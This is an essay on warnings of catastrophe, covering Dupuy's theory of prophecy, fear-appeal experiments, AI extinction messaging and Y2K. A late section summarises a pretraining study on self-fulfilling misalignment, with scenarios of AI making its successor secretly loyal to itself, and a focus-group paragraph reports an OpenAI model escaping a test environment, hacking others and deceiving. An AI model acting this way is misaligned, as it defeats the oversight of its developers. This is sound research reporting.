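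Dupuy begins his 2005 talk *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* with the question of why people fail to act. He rejects the usual answer that they are too uncertain about the danger. He thinks they often know enough but can't believe what they know. He quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who felt before the First World War that such a war was both probable and impossible. When Germany declared war on France in 1914, Bergson was surprised by how easily the war became part of ordinary reality. If people do prevent a catastrophe, it continues to seem impossible, and their efforts look unnecessary.

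Dupuy partly blames the way people think about time. In what he calls "occurring time", the future is like a tree, and people's choices decide which branch becomes real. As long as some branches avoid the catastrophe, people can assume they are on one of them. He also mentions an English researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. This suggests that telling people about a solution would be a simpler remedy.

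Dupuy's favourite illustration is a retelling of the flood story by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes as if a relative had died. When people ask who is dead, he says that they are, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false". Dupuy thinks Noah succeeds because he makes the future seem as real as the past. In Genesis, however, only Noah's family joins him on the ark, and Anders's parable is not evidence that mourning in advance would persuade anyone else.

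### The traffic forecaster and the prophet

In his April 2020 article *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy contrasts a prophet with Bison futé, the French traffic information service. If Bison futé forecasts heavy traffic on Saturday morning, it describes what would happen if drivers kept to their plans. When some of them leave earlier or take another road, the traffic is lighter, and nobody has made a mistake. He agrees that such a warning is not paradoxical.

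A prophet, on his definition, announces the one future that will happen. People believe the prophet and react, so he must choose a future that their reactions will help to produce, or at least won't prevent. In other words, he must find a fixed point, like the forecasters in the papers of 1954. He pretends to have received the future from God, but he has worked out in advance how his hearers will behave.

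Predicting a future that people want can help bring it about. Dupuy gives the example of French economic planners, who used consultations and research to produce a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on. Their actions were meant to make it come true. It is harder to see how this could work for a future that people fear, because if they prevent the catastrophe, the prophet's prediction turns out to be wrong.

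Traffic forecasts can fall on either side of this contrast. In his 2005 talk, Dupuy counted them among the prophecies of modern life, along with election forecasts and predictions of economic growth. A forecast of traffic jams may or may not allow for the drivers who will change their plans after hearing it, and its wording doesn't show which. Estimates of P(doom) are ambiguous in the same way.

### "Barring an accident"

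To solve his paradox, Dupuy proposes another way of thinking about time, which he calls "projected time". People treat the future as fixed and imagine looking back from it at the present. He describes a loop in which their expectations affect their actions, and their actions cause the future, which must match what they expected.

A future in which catastrophe is certain can't complete the loop, because people who feared it would prevent it. Nor can a future with no catastrophe, because people would have nothing to fear and would stop taking precautions. His solution is a future in which people avoid the catastrophe, "barring an accident" that has a very small probability, ε. He argues that the probability ε of failure is what makes deterrence work with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, people would lose the fear that makes them careful.

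In occurring time, success and failure would be two branches, and only one would become real. Dupuy insists that in projected time both belong to the same fixed future, and he compares them to the superposed states of quantum mechanics. In 2020 he added that ordinary probabilities can't describe this kind of uncertainty.

Dupuy's main historical example is the Cold War, when the world came close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, concluded that people had been lucky and that deterrence didn't work. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected the world by keeping people from becoming complacent. Both explanations fit the fact that no nuclear war took place, so the example doesn't show which is right.

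*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a philosophical article that reconstructs Dupuy's theory, offers an easier version in which the catastrophe is certain but has no date, and people can keep postponing it as long as they stay vigilant. Dupuy rejects this version because it makes the catastrophe both fated and avoidable, and because people might conclude that their efforts were useless. In the article's account of his full theory, the prophet says that by some later time the catastrophe will necessarily have happened. If that time comes without a catastrophe, the statement becomes false, but it was still true when the prophet made it. This keeps the theory consistent, but has the serious drawback that a true prediction no longer has to come true.

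### Dupuy against the collapse theorists

Dupuy wants catastrophe to seem fixed, yet he strongly criticises the French writers known as collapsologists, who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens wrote a widely read book on the subject in 2015. In 2019 Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, wrote that collapse was "certain" around 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now make only marginal changes to the fatal course.

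Dupuy says that the collapsologists quote Jonas without understanding him. They can influence the public, but they don't account for this influence in their announcements. By presenting collapse as certain, they discourage people from acting and so make collapse more likely. Optimists who think that humanity always escapes have the same effect. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that people who are certain of war help to cause it, while people who are certain of peace become careless and lead everyone into war without meaning to. In the invented example, announcing a risk of either 0 or 0.9 leaves the actual risk at 0.9.

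He also objects to writers who say he believes that treating a catastrophe as certain gives people the best chance of avoiding it. He calls this view absurd and says they have confused *certain* with *necessary*. In his theory, everything that happens in a fixed future is necessary, but the catastrophe is part of that future only as a possible accident. Few people in an ordinary audience would notice this distinction. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, think the whole dispute rests on a misunderstanding and is largely unfounded.

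In an interview published by IHU (2020), the website of a Brazilian university institute, the French philosopher Catherine Larrère also distinguishes Jonas and Dupuy, who include catastrophe in their projections in order to avoid it, from the collapsologists. According to Le Monde, people who keep predicting the end of the world may encourage *aquoibonisme*, from the French for "what's the use?". The newspaper adds that any disaster will probably vary across time and place, so it is premature to call it global and inescapable.

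### Does an ordinary "unless" remove the paradox?

The simplest reply to Dupuy is that a prophet of doom can give a conditional warning, as Bison futé does. He can say that the city will fall unless people change, and he is not a false prophet if they change and it survives. The paradox arises only if he must announce the one future that will happen. Biblical prophets didn't always have to do this, because Jeremiah's rule was that God may relent if a threatened nation turns back, even though Jonah was angry when Nineveh survived. Dupuy's prophet, who describes a fixed history, is more like the angel in Daniel.

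Dupuy recognises that the ordinary account of prevention is coherent, but he wants another because he thinks conditional warnings have failed to make people act. *Diabolical Diagramming* reports that he thinks a theory of time should be consistent and "not true, but useful". Whether projected time would be useful depends on how people behave. His evidence that conditional warnings are too weak is that scientists warned about global warming for decades while governments did very little. But governments may have failed to act because action was expensive or because powerful industries opposed it. Dupuy would need to show that governments would have done more if they had thought of the catastrophe as fixed.

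The very small ε also poses a difficulty. In the invented example, if the forecaster announces a risk of 0.01, people relax and the true risk is about 0.89. A very small risk can be a fixed point only if people work as hard to prevent it as they would to prevent a large one. Airlines, for example, keep crashes rare because their engineers and pilots keep taking the danger seriously. But we can describe this with ordinary probabilities and a fixed point, without supposing that the future is fixed.

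Dupuy says that a prophet's method works best when people don't know that he has allowed for their reactions. A warning that relies on this has the same problem as announcing 0.8 for effect, because people may stop trusting the speaker when they find out. He also describes a more democratic version, in which a community agrees to treat the future as fixed although everyone knows that it depends on what they do. That avoids the deception, but because people know this, they may go back to thinking of the future as a tree with branches.

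*Diabolical Diagramming* raises the political objection that enlightened doomsaying works only if people, including those who profit from the present course, coordinate around the same picture of the future. The fossil fuel industry has little reason to take part, and recognising this might discourage everyone else. The political theorist Benoît Pelopidas has similarly suggested that people who see how hard the idea would be to put into practice may just hope for good luck. Dupuy admits that the idea is not a blueprint for political action.

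### Do AI warnings need projected time?

In 2005 Dupuy cited the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned five years earlier that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. Dupuy's account of knowing without believing might also apply to AI. Company leaders who sign a statement about extinction and then return to work may know about a danger they can't quite believe in. Or they may believe in it fully and expect a rival to go ahead if they stop.

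The prominent people who warn about AI don't need his theory of time. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is conditional, like Bison futé's forecast. If governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence and humanity survives, the warning can still have been true.

Yudkowsky's statement "I expect that we all die" is a different kind of prediction because it includes what he thinks people will do. But it doesn't require a fixed future either. He may believe that his words will make almost no difference to the risk. If the risk stays at 99 per cent whatever he says, 99 per cent is a fixed point and announcing it does no harm. If people would have acted but give up because they hear that figure, he has helped to cause the disaster he predicted. His forecast would look equally accurate in both cases. Amodei's charge that such beliefs are self-fulfilling and Yudkowsky's defence of saying them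 aloud therefore both depend on how people react.

Dupuy's point about successful prevention is more useful to people who warn of AI extinction than his solution is. The ban Yudkowsky wants could last for decades. If it worked, nobody would see the disaster it prevented, and people might come to think the ban had never been necessary. After thirty years, they would probably find it much harder to believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, even though that might be just as true as when the ban began.

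## What experiments show about doom messages

In the invented example of a forecaster, people gave up when they heard the risk was above 80 per cent. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how real people respond to frightening messages, mostly about smoking, alcohol and disease. They call these messages *fear appeals* because the speaker describes a danger to make people change what they do.

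Early findings suggested caution. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Janis and Feshbach described several ways people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. Some stop paying attention. Some become aggressive towards the speaker and reject the argument, an extreme example being King Jehoiakim, who had the prophet Uriah killed. Others forget the message, lose interest in the subject or play down the threat.

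### Threat and efficacy

One explanation was that speakers were using too much fear. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* lists several theories, including the "inverted U" theory, in which moderate fear persuades best and people resist anything more frightening. The forecaster's audience behaved roughly like this.

The communication researcher Kim Witte combined the earlier theories into the *extended parallel process model*, now one of the most widely used, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. Those who see no serious threat ignore the message. Those who do then judge *efficacy*, meaning whether a remedy exists, works and is within reach. If they think there is such a remedy, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated.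 Otherwise they stay afraid and try to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject or resisting the message.

On this model, no level of fear is always too much. The forecaster's 80 per cent limit would rise if she told people what they could do and they believed her. Ezekiel and Danforth seem to have understood this when they answered their listeners' despair.

The model fits AI warnings less well than it fits health campaigns. A smoker can quit on his own, but no individual can ban superintelligence. To feel able to act, a reader of Yudkowsky and Soares has to believe both that governments could enforce a ban and that an ordinary person can influence governments. Even a detailed description of the ban can leave the reader feeling powerless.

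### What the health research found

*Misinformation lingers in memory*, an article about vaccination, summarises two meta-analyses that combined the results of many fear-appeal studies. Witte and Allen found that fear appeals can make a threat seem more severe and change behaviour, at least when people believe they can protect themselves. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals influence attitudes, intentions and behaviour, especially under specific circumstances.

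The same article adds that fear appeals seem to work better when they recommend a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommend something people must keep doing. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a ban on superintelligence, because governments would have to enforce it for decades. But a government signs a treaty only once, and fear might help get it signed.

Specialists still disagree about how useful fear is. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. A review by Kok and colleagues concluded that they work only in very rare cases, and several other researchers published replies. Fear can also backfire. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, more of them came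 to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

Much of the favourable evidence is about what people think or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 studies, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a frightening message, and found no difference in how many got the vaccine.

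### Sharing a post and planting a tree

The gap between easy and demanding actions was especially clear in an experiment on climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. They randomly assigned each person to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a passage from a literary text.

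The researchers then measured four things. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, both from 0 to 100. They said whether they would share a post about reducing emissions. They could also do up to eight pages of a tedious task of picking out certain numbers, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

People who read the doom message were 12.1 per cent more willing to share the post than the control group (94 per cent credible range 9.8 to 14.6). No other message increased sharing as much as the doom message, but its readers also planted fewer trees. The message did not reduce support for climate policies on average, though it did among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate.

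The post claimed that giving up meat and dairy for two out of three meals could cut a person's food-related carbon emissions by 60 per cent. The doom message made people more willing to share this advice but less willing to do the task they were given.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some participants may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against such a huge problem. This would fit Witte's model. But the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and people may have run out of time or patience before the planting task, which came last. When the researchers adjusted for time, some messages still reduced planting, while five others, not including the doom message, now increased it.

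The experiment also included a message about effective collective action, which is closer to an efficacy message. It increased support for climate policies among people who already had a modest to high belief in climate change, but it didn't get them to plant more trees. Before the adjustment for time, none of the eleven messages increased tree planting. The researchers tested the messages separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have worked harder after reading about both the danger and the remedy.

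These results probably apply to AI only in part. The participants were already mostly convinced about climate change, with an average belief score of 85.7 out of 100. If frightening messages backfire among doubters, that could be a bigger problem for AI warnings, because many more people doubt that AI could kill everyone.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's catastrophic risks, another about its immediate harms and the third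 about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings rose modestly on a five-point scale, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But the headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them expected those harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though this fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

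This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, since people can worry about two things at once. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased software, even if readers would have cared about both. Reading five headlines once is also very different from hearing the same warning for years.

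Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the results in their article are about how people rated the risks. Those ratings can't show whether the headlines made anyone more likely to act.

### Fear, hope and a pause

Johanna's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and moved on to hope.

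The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9 per cent gave the highest rating, seven out of seven, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect.

She also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for this, the hope article most, though the differences between them were not statistically significant. Her analysis suggests that readers of the hope article were more likely to think regulation would work. Fear also increased support, so the best message might include both a danger and a credible remedy, as Witte would expect.

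The result was different for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear article increased support the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. The hope article described efforts that other people were already making, so readers may have concluded that the problem was already being handled. That could explain why hopeful people were less supportive, even if hope comes from believing in a remedy. A speaker who wants people to demand a pause has to persuade them that it would help and also that things will go badly without it.

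The mixed results partly reflect the study's design. It used only one article for each tone, so any other difference in the writing could have affected the answers. Johanna says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that readers should interpret the results with caution.

### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys.

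The median estimate of the risk of extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, so the median moved up by only one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to show much about experts, but another survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also found little change. AI experts who read articles about safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

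The Harvard survey had no control group, and its subjects had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may have given higher figures afterwards because they thought the speaker wanted them to. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped write up the study.

People gave their estimates on the assumption, stated in the question, that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so those who raised their estimates could have left either hopeful about a treaty or in despair. The survey didn't cover what they thought a treaty could achieve or what they did next. But the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent, so the talk at least didn't make people stop caring.

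### Starting with jobs and children

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group.

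The researchers, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, offer three explanations. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or reject the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so they find rapid progress in AI hard to imagine. And people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. They suggest that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may grab attention and then make people defensive by reminding them of death.

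That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that many people don't believe the threat. In Witte's model, people who see no serious threat need better evidence, while those too frightened to think about it need a remedy. We can't tell from the low scores for existential risk which of the two a campaigner should provide. The Harvard newcomers became more worried after hearing a blunt argument about extinction, which suggests that at least some people can listen to one, though the newcomers were unusually interested to begin with.

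The researchers also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides involving AI chatbots. The timing suggests that a concrete harm can create demand for rules more quickly than an abstract one. But a parent who searches for "AI regulation" may only want rules on chatbots for teenagers, so Soares's objection to campaigning on other harms still applies.

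Campaigners may be able to combine present harms, future catastrophes and a remedy in one message. The consultancy Engagious's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants continuously rated what they heard. The story that worked with liberal and conservative men and women began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. It turned to future catastrophes only after that, and ended with a case for safety guardrails. In this order, each step makes the next more believable, and the listener is left with something to ask for. Focus groups are small, however, and can't show whether the order or the ending made the story work.

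### Do people think AI's course can be changed?

In Witte's model, this is the most important thing to know about the audience, but most surveys measure what people want instead. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI (80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans), and 8 per cent said it had done too much. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent chose "too quickly" and 2 per cent "too slowly". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and found that three-quarters wanted strong regulation.

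A person can want the government to do more and still believe that it never will, or that rules wouldn't work. The most suggestive figures come from a March 2026 Ipsos poll, as summarised by the advocacy group Public Citizen. In it, 66 per cent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76 per cent felt that people need to keep up with it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 per cent agreed with both, because the two figures add up to 142 per cent.

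Those people may want AI to slow down but expect that it won't, and so think they had better learn to live with it, which would be a mild fatalism. Or they may just mean that workers should learn to use new tools, however fast the tools arrive. A pollster could find out by asking people whether they think governments can slow AI down and whether their own actions would make a difference.

### The missing comparison

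None of these experiments compares a conditional warning of extinction with a fatalistic one. Johanna's comes closest, but her fear article left out remedies without calling them useless, and her hope article differed from it in tone as well as content. Vlasceanu and colleagues used only one doom message, so they couldn't compare messages with and without a way out.

Researchers could test this directly by giving groups of readers the same article, with the same arguments and probability of extinction, but different endings. One ending would explain how governments could prevent the disaster, and another would say that nobody can. A third might say that people can prevent it but not explain how, like the one-sentence statement of 2023. The researchers should then measure something that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator, because the climate experiment found that a message can encourage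 easy actions and discourage harder ones.

Until someone does this, Amodei's charge that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling has only indirect support. Witte's model predicts that a fatalistic message will make people avoid the subject, and the health research broadly fits her model. But neither shows how many people would give up, or whether they would otherwise have acted.

### When the hearer is a language model

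Amodei was talking about people who lose hope. Some researchers worry that warnings could fulfill themselves more directly, because AI systems learn from them. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. The text used in this stage, called *pretraining*, includes science fiction about murderous computers and essays about how a superintelligence might deceive its makers. In *post-training*, developers train the model on examples of good answers so that it becomes a helpful assistant.

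A model that has learned to predict text about AI may also use what it learned to predict how an AI behaves. If most of that text describes AI systems that lie and seek power, the model may do the same when told "You are an AI assistant." The researcher Alex Turner discussed this idea in 2025 under the name *self-fulfilling misalignment*. It resembles Merton's story of the bank, except that the text changes the model directly, whereas the rumour harmed the bank through its depositors.

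Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the first controlled test. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The main models learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and differed only in what they had read about AI:

- One learned from ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
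- For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9 per cent of the documents.
- Others learned from ordinary web text plus invented documents in which an AI faces a dangerous choice and behaves badly.
- The rest learned from ordinary web text plus similar documents in which the AI behaves well.

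The invented documents included news articles, research papers and stories, and made up about 1 per cent of the text when the researchers spread them throughout pretraining. In some versions, the researchers added them only near the end.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action, counting only the 2,671 scenarios that the researchers also used as the basis for the invented documents. For the second column, they told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

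| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI, only in the last 1% of training | 74% | 43% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI, only in the last 1% of training | 1% | 9% |

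Before post-training, the results fit the hypothesis. Models trained on less text about AI chose the bad action less often, and models trained on more text about badly behaved AI chose it more often. Examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than bad ones when the researchers spread both throughout training. Good examples also cut the rate of bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent on another 1,503 scenarios, which were taken from textbooks and for which the researchers had written no documents. Bad examples spread throughout training made no difference on those scenarios.

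Post-training reduced these effects but did not erase them. The model shown bad examples at the very end of pretraining had been 29 percentage points above the ordinary model, and it was still 9 points above after post-training. A model shown good examples was still about 25 points below.

In one case, however, the model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout its training ended up with a lower rate of bad behaviour than the ordinary model, 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training, as other researchers have found with toxic language. They don't have a firm explanation, and the model had already improved unexpectedly before post-training began.

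### What this means for published warnings

The experiment supports the general claim that what people write about AI can affect how AI behaves, but it provides much less evidence about extinction warnings in particular. The researchers removed almost everything about AI, from films to news reports, so the difference between 45 and 31 per cent can't show how much of the harm came from warnings and how much from fictional AIs such as HAL 9000.

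The invented documents also differ from most warnings because each describes an AI choosing a harmful action and explains why the AI rejected the alternative. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction describes no AI behaviour, and Yudkowsky's article in TIME is mostly about what governments should do. A detailed story of an AI takeover is closer to the invented documents. One of the test scenarios came from such a story, the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, in which an AI called Agent-4 must decide whose goals its successor will serve.

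The quantities are also hard to compare with real life. The researchers added 5 billion tokens of examples of badly behaved AI to the main stage of pretraining, or 50,000 books if a book contains about 100,000 tokens. The version with documents added only at the end used 500 million tokens, or 5,000 books. A single new warning would be a tiny addition to what is already on the internet, though people who write about AI risk have collectively published a great deal.

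Multiple-choice answers also don't show what a model would do if it could act. Tice and colleagues say their models are far behind the most advanced ones and that their post-training was simpler than what leading companies use. The most worrying systems would be much more capable, and nobody knows whether the text they are trained on would affect them more or less.

If doom messages in training data do affect how models behave, silence is not the obvious remedy, because removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples. Many of those examples discuss the danger openly, showing an AI that considers deceiving people or resisting shutdown and then decides against it. Developers can add such documents near the end of training, though this lowers scores on tests of general ability by a few points. The companies that train a model, not the people who publish warnings, control what goes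 into it.

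## What the record of past warnings shows

The experiments on doom messages lasted about an hour at most, and the researchers didn't track whether a disaster came. Real warnings allow a longer test, because we can look back at what people predicted, what they did and what happened next. But a threatened city that survives may never have been in danger, a problem Jeremiah's defenders also faced.

Some invented figures show what kind of evidence would help. An engineer thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, disaster strikes nine times in ten without repairs and one time in ten with them. Suppose everyone makes the repairs and nothing happens. The probability that the danger was real is now

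(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

She has learned almost nothing. But if a town that made no repairs also comes to no harm, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

The best evidence of whether a warning was right comes from places where nobody acted on it. Where there are no such places, the warning is easier to judge if its mechanism is known, especially if engineers can trigger it on purpose, and if there is a record of near misses.

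### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s programmers saved expensive storage space by writing years with two digits. They expected their programs to be obsolete long before 2000, but many were still running in the 1990s. A computer that read "00" as 1900 would get ages, expiry dates and interest payments wrong. People feared that enough systems would fail at once to stop power, banking and transport.

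In June 1998, Senator Robert Bennett, who led a US Senate committee on the Year 2000 computer problem, said he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession (FindLaw, *Year 2000 Report*, 1999). Some people expected the end of civilisation and stored canned food. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American response, gave a conditional warning. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) quotes him as saying that if people had done nothing more after early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end".

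*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the Y2K problem at about $100 billion. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives a rough worldwide figure of $300 billion to $500 billion.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a supposed 100-year film rental. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. The Senate committee counted hundreds of problems but no serious disruption.

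Thomas, who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the Y2K problem, calls it a "near miss". He can point to failures that engineers triggered deliberately in tests. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. In 1998 a Swedish utility tried the same thing at a nuclear power station, and the computers shut down the reactor.

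### What the unprepared countries show

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the Y2K scare in newspaper articles before 2000, thinks most of the money spent on preparing for it was wasted. Countries that had prepared late or poorly had no more trouble than others, and neither did small businesses that had done little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Quiggin would have repaired the most critical systems in advance and left the rest until they broke, a policy known as "fix on failure".

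The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which helped governments share information, explains the latecomers' luck differently. In 1996 repairs cost one or two dollars per line of code, but better tools cut this to a few cents. Latecomers could also learn from others which equipment needed attention. The Senate committee adds that many turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

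Italy had made some preparations. The Center compared countries by their spending in 1999 per telephone line, a rough substitute for the number of computer systems. In the figures Thomas quotes, Italy spent $97 and the United States $195. Bulgaria, which spent $2, is a better example of a country that hardly acted, and the Center reports no serious national disruption there or anywhere else. But Bulgarians probably depended less on computers, and they could use software that foreign companies had already fixed.

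The comparison is good evidence that the last billions spent achieved little. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because no country was cut off from everyone else's repairs.

The Y2K warning was probably right about some systems and wrong about others. Errors in financial software were common and easy to demonstrate. The frightening stories about power stations and lifts depended on chips built into machinery. Experts knew how these chips could fail but seem to have overestimated how often they would. In late 1998 and early 1999 they projected that 2 to 3 per cent would fail, but according to the Senate committee, tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, a rate at least 2,000 times lower.

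"Fix on failure" also has a weakness, because it works only if people can see the failure and survive it. Thomas illustrates this with a computer system used in nine British hospitals, which from January 2000 miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

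Nearly everyone who has judged the case had a stake in the conclusion. Thomas had sold repairs, the committee and the Center were assessing their own work, and Quiggin had been a public sceptic. Thomas does concede that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell equipment and some to get attention for a real problem. Quiggin explains that few officials resisted because they risked blame for any breakdown if they spent too little, but could always credit the repairs for the lack of breakdowns if they spent too much. Maimonides' rule protects a prophet of disaster in much the same way.

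### Dooms that did not arrive

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation through new weapons, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter or global warming. He finds that writers repeatedly show that a catastrophe is possible and then announce that it is near, and that the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. He regards AI as the latest example.

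His list mixes false alarms with dangers that people acted to reduce. He counts pollution among the failed prophecies, but he also says that rich countries made industry clean up in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Pollution therefore seems closer to the case of Nineveh, where people heeded the warning, than to a false alarm.

The list also cannot contain a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The failure of every past extinction warning is therefore weak evidence against a new one. Predictions of smaller catastrophes are a fairer test, because people would survive to confirm them. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich popularised the idea that overpopulation would lead to mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. This didn't happen, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates.

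A warning can also change what people do without preventing what they feared. After the First World War, many politicians thought another such war would end civilisation, and the great powers signed a treaty limiting their warships. The Second World War still came. Civilisation survived it, though Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed around 7 per cent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

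### Can anyone test the AI warnings?

The best of these tests work poorly for warnings of AI extinction. No country can serve as an early example for the others, as Italy did, because an extinction caused by one developer's mistake would include everyone. Researchers can make today's models deceive people or cheat in experiments, but they can't set a clock forward to see how a superintelligence would behave. They can compare companies with strict and loose safeguards, but only on accidents short of extinction.

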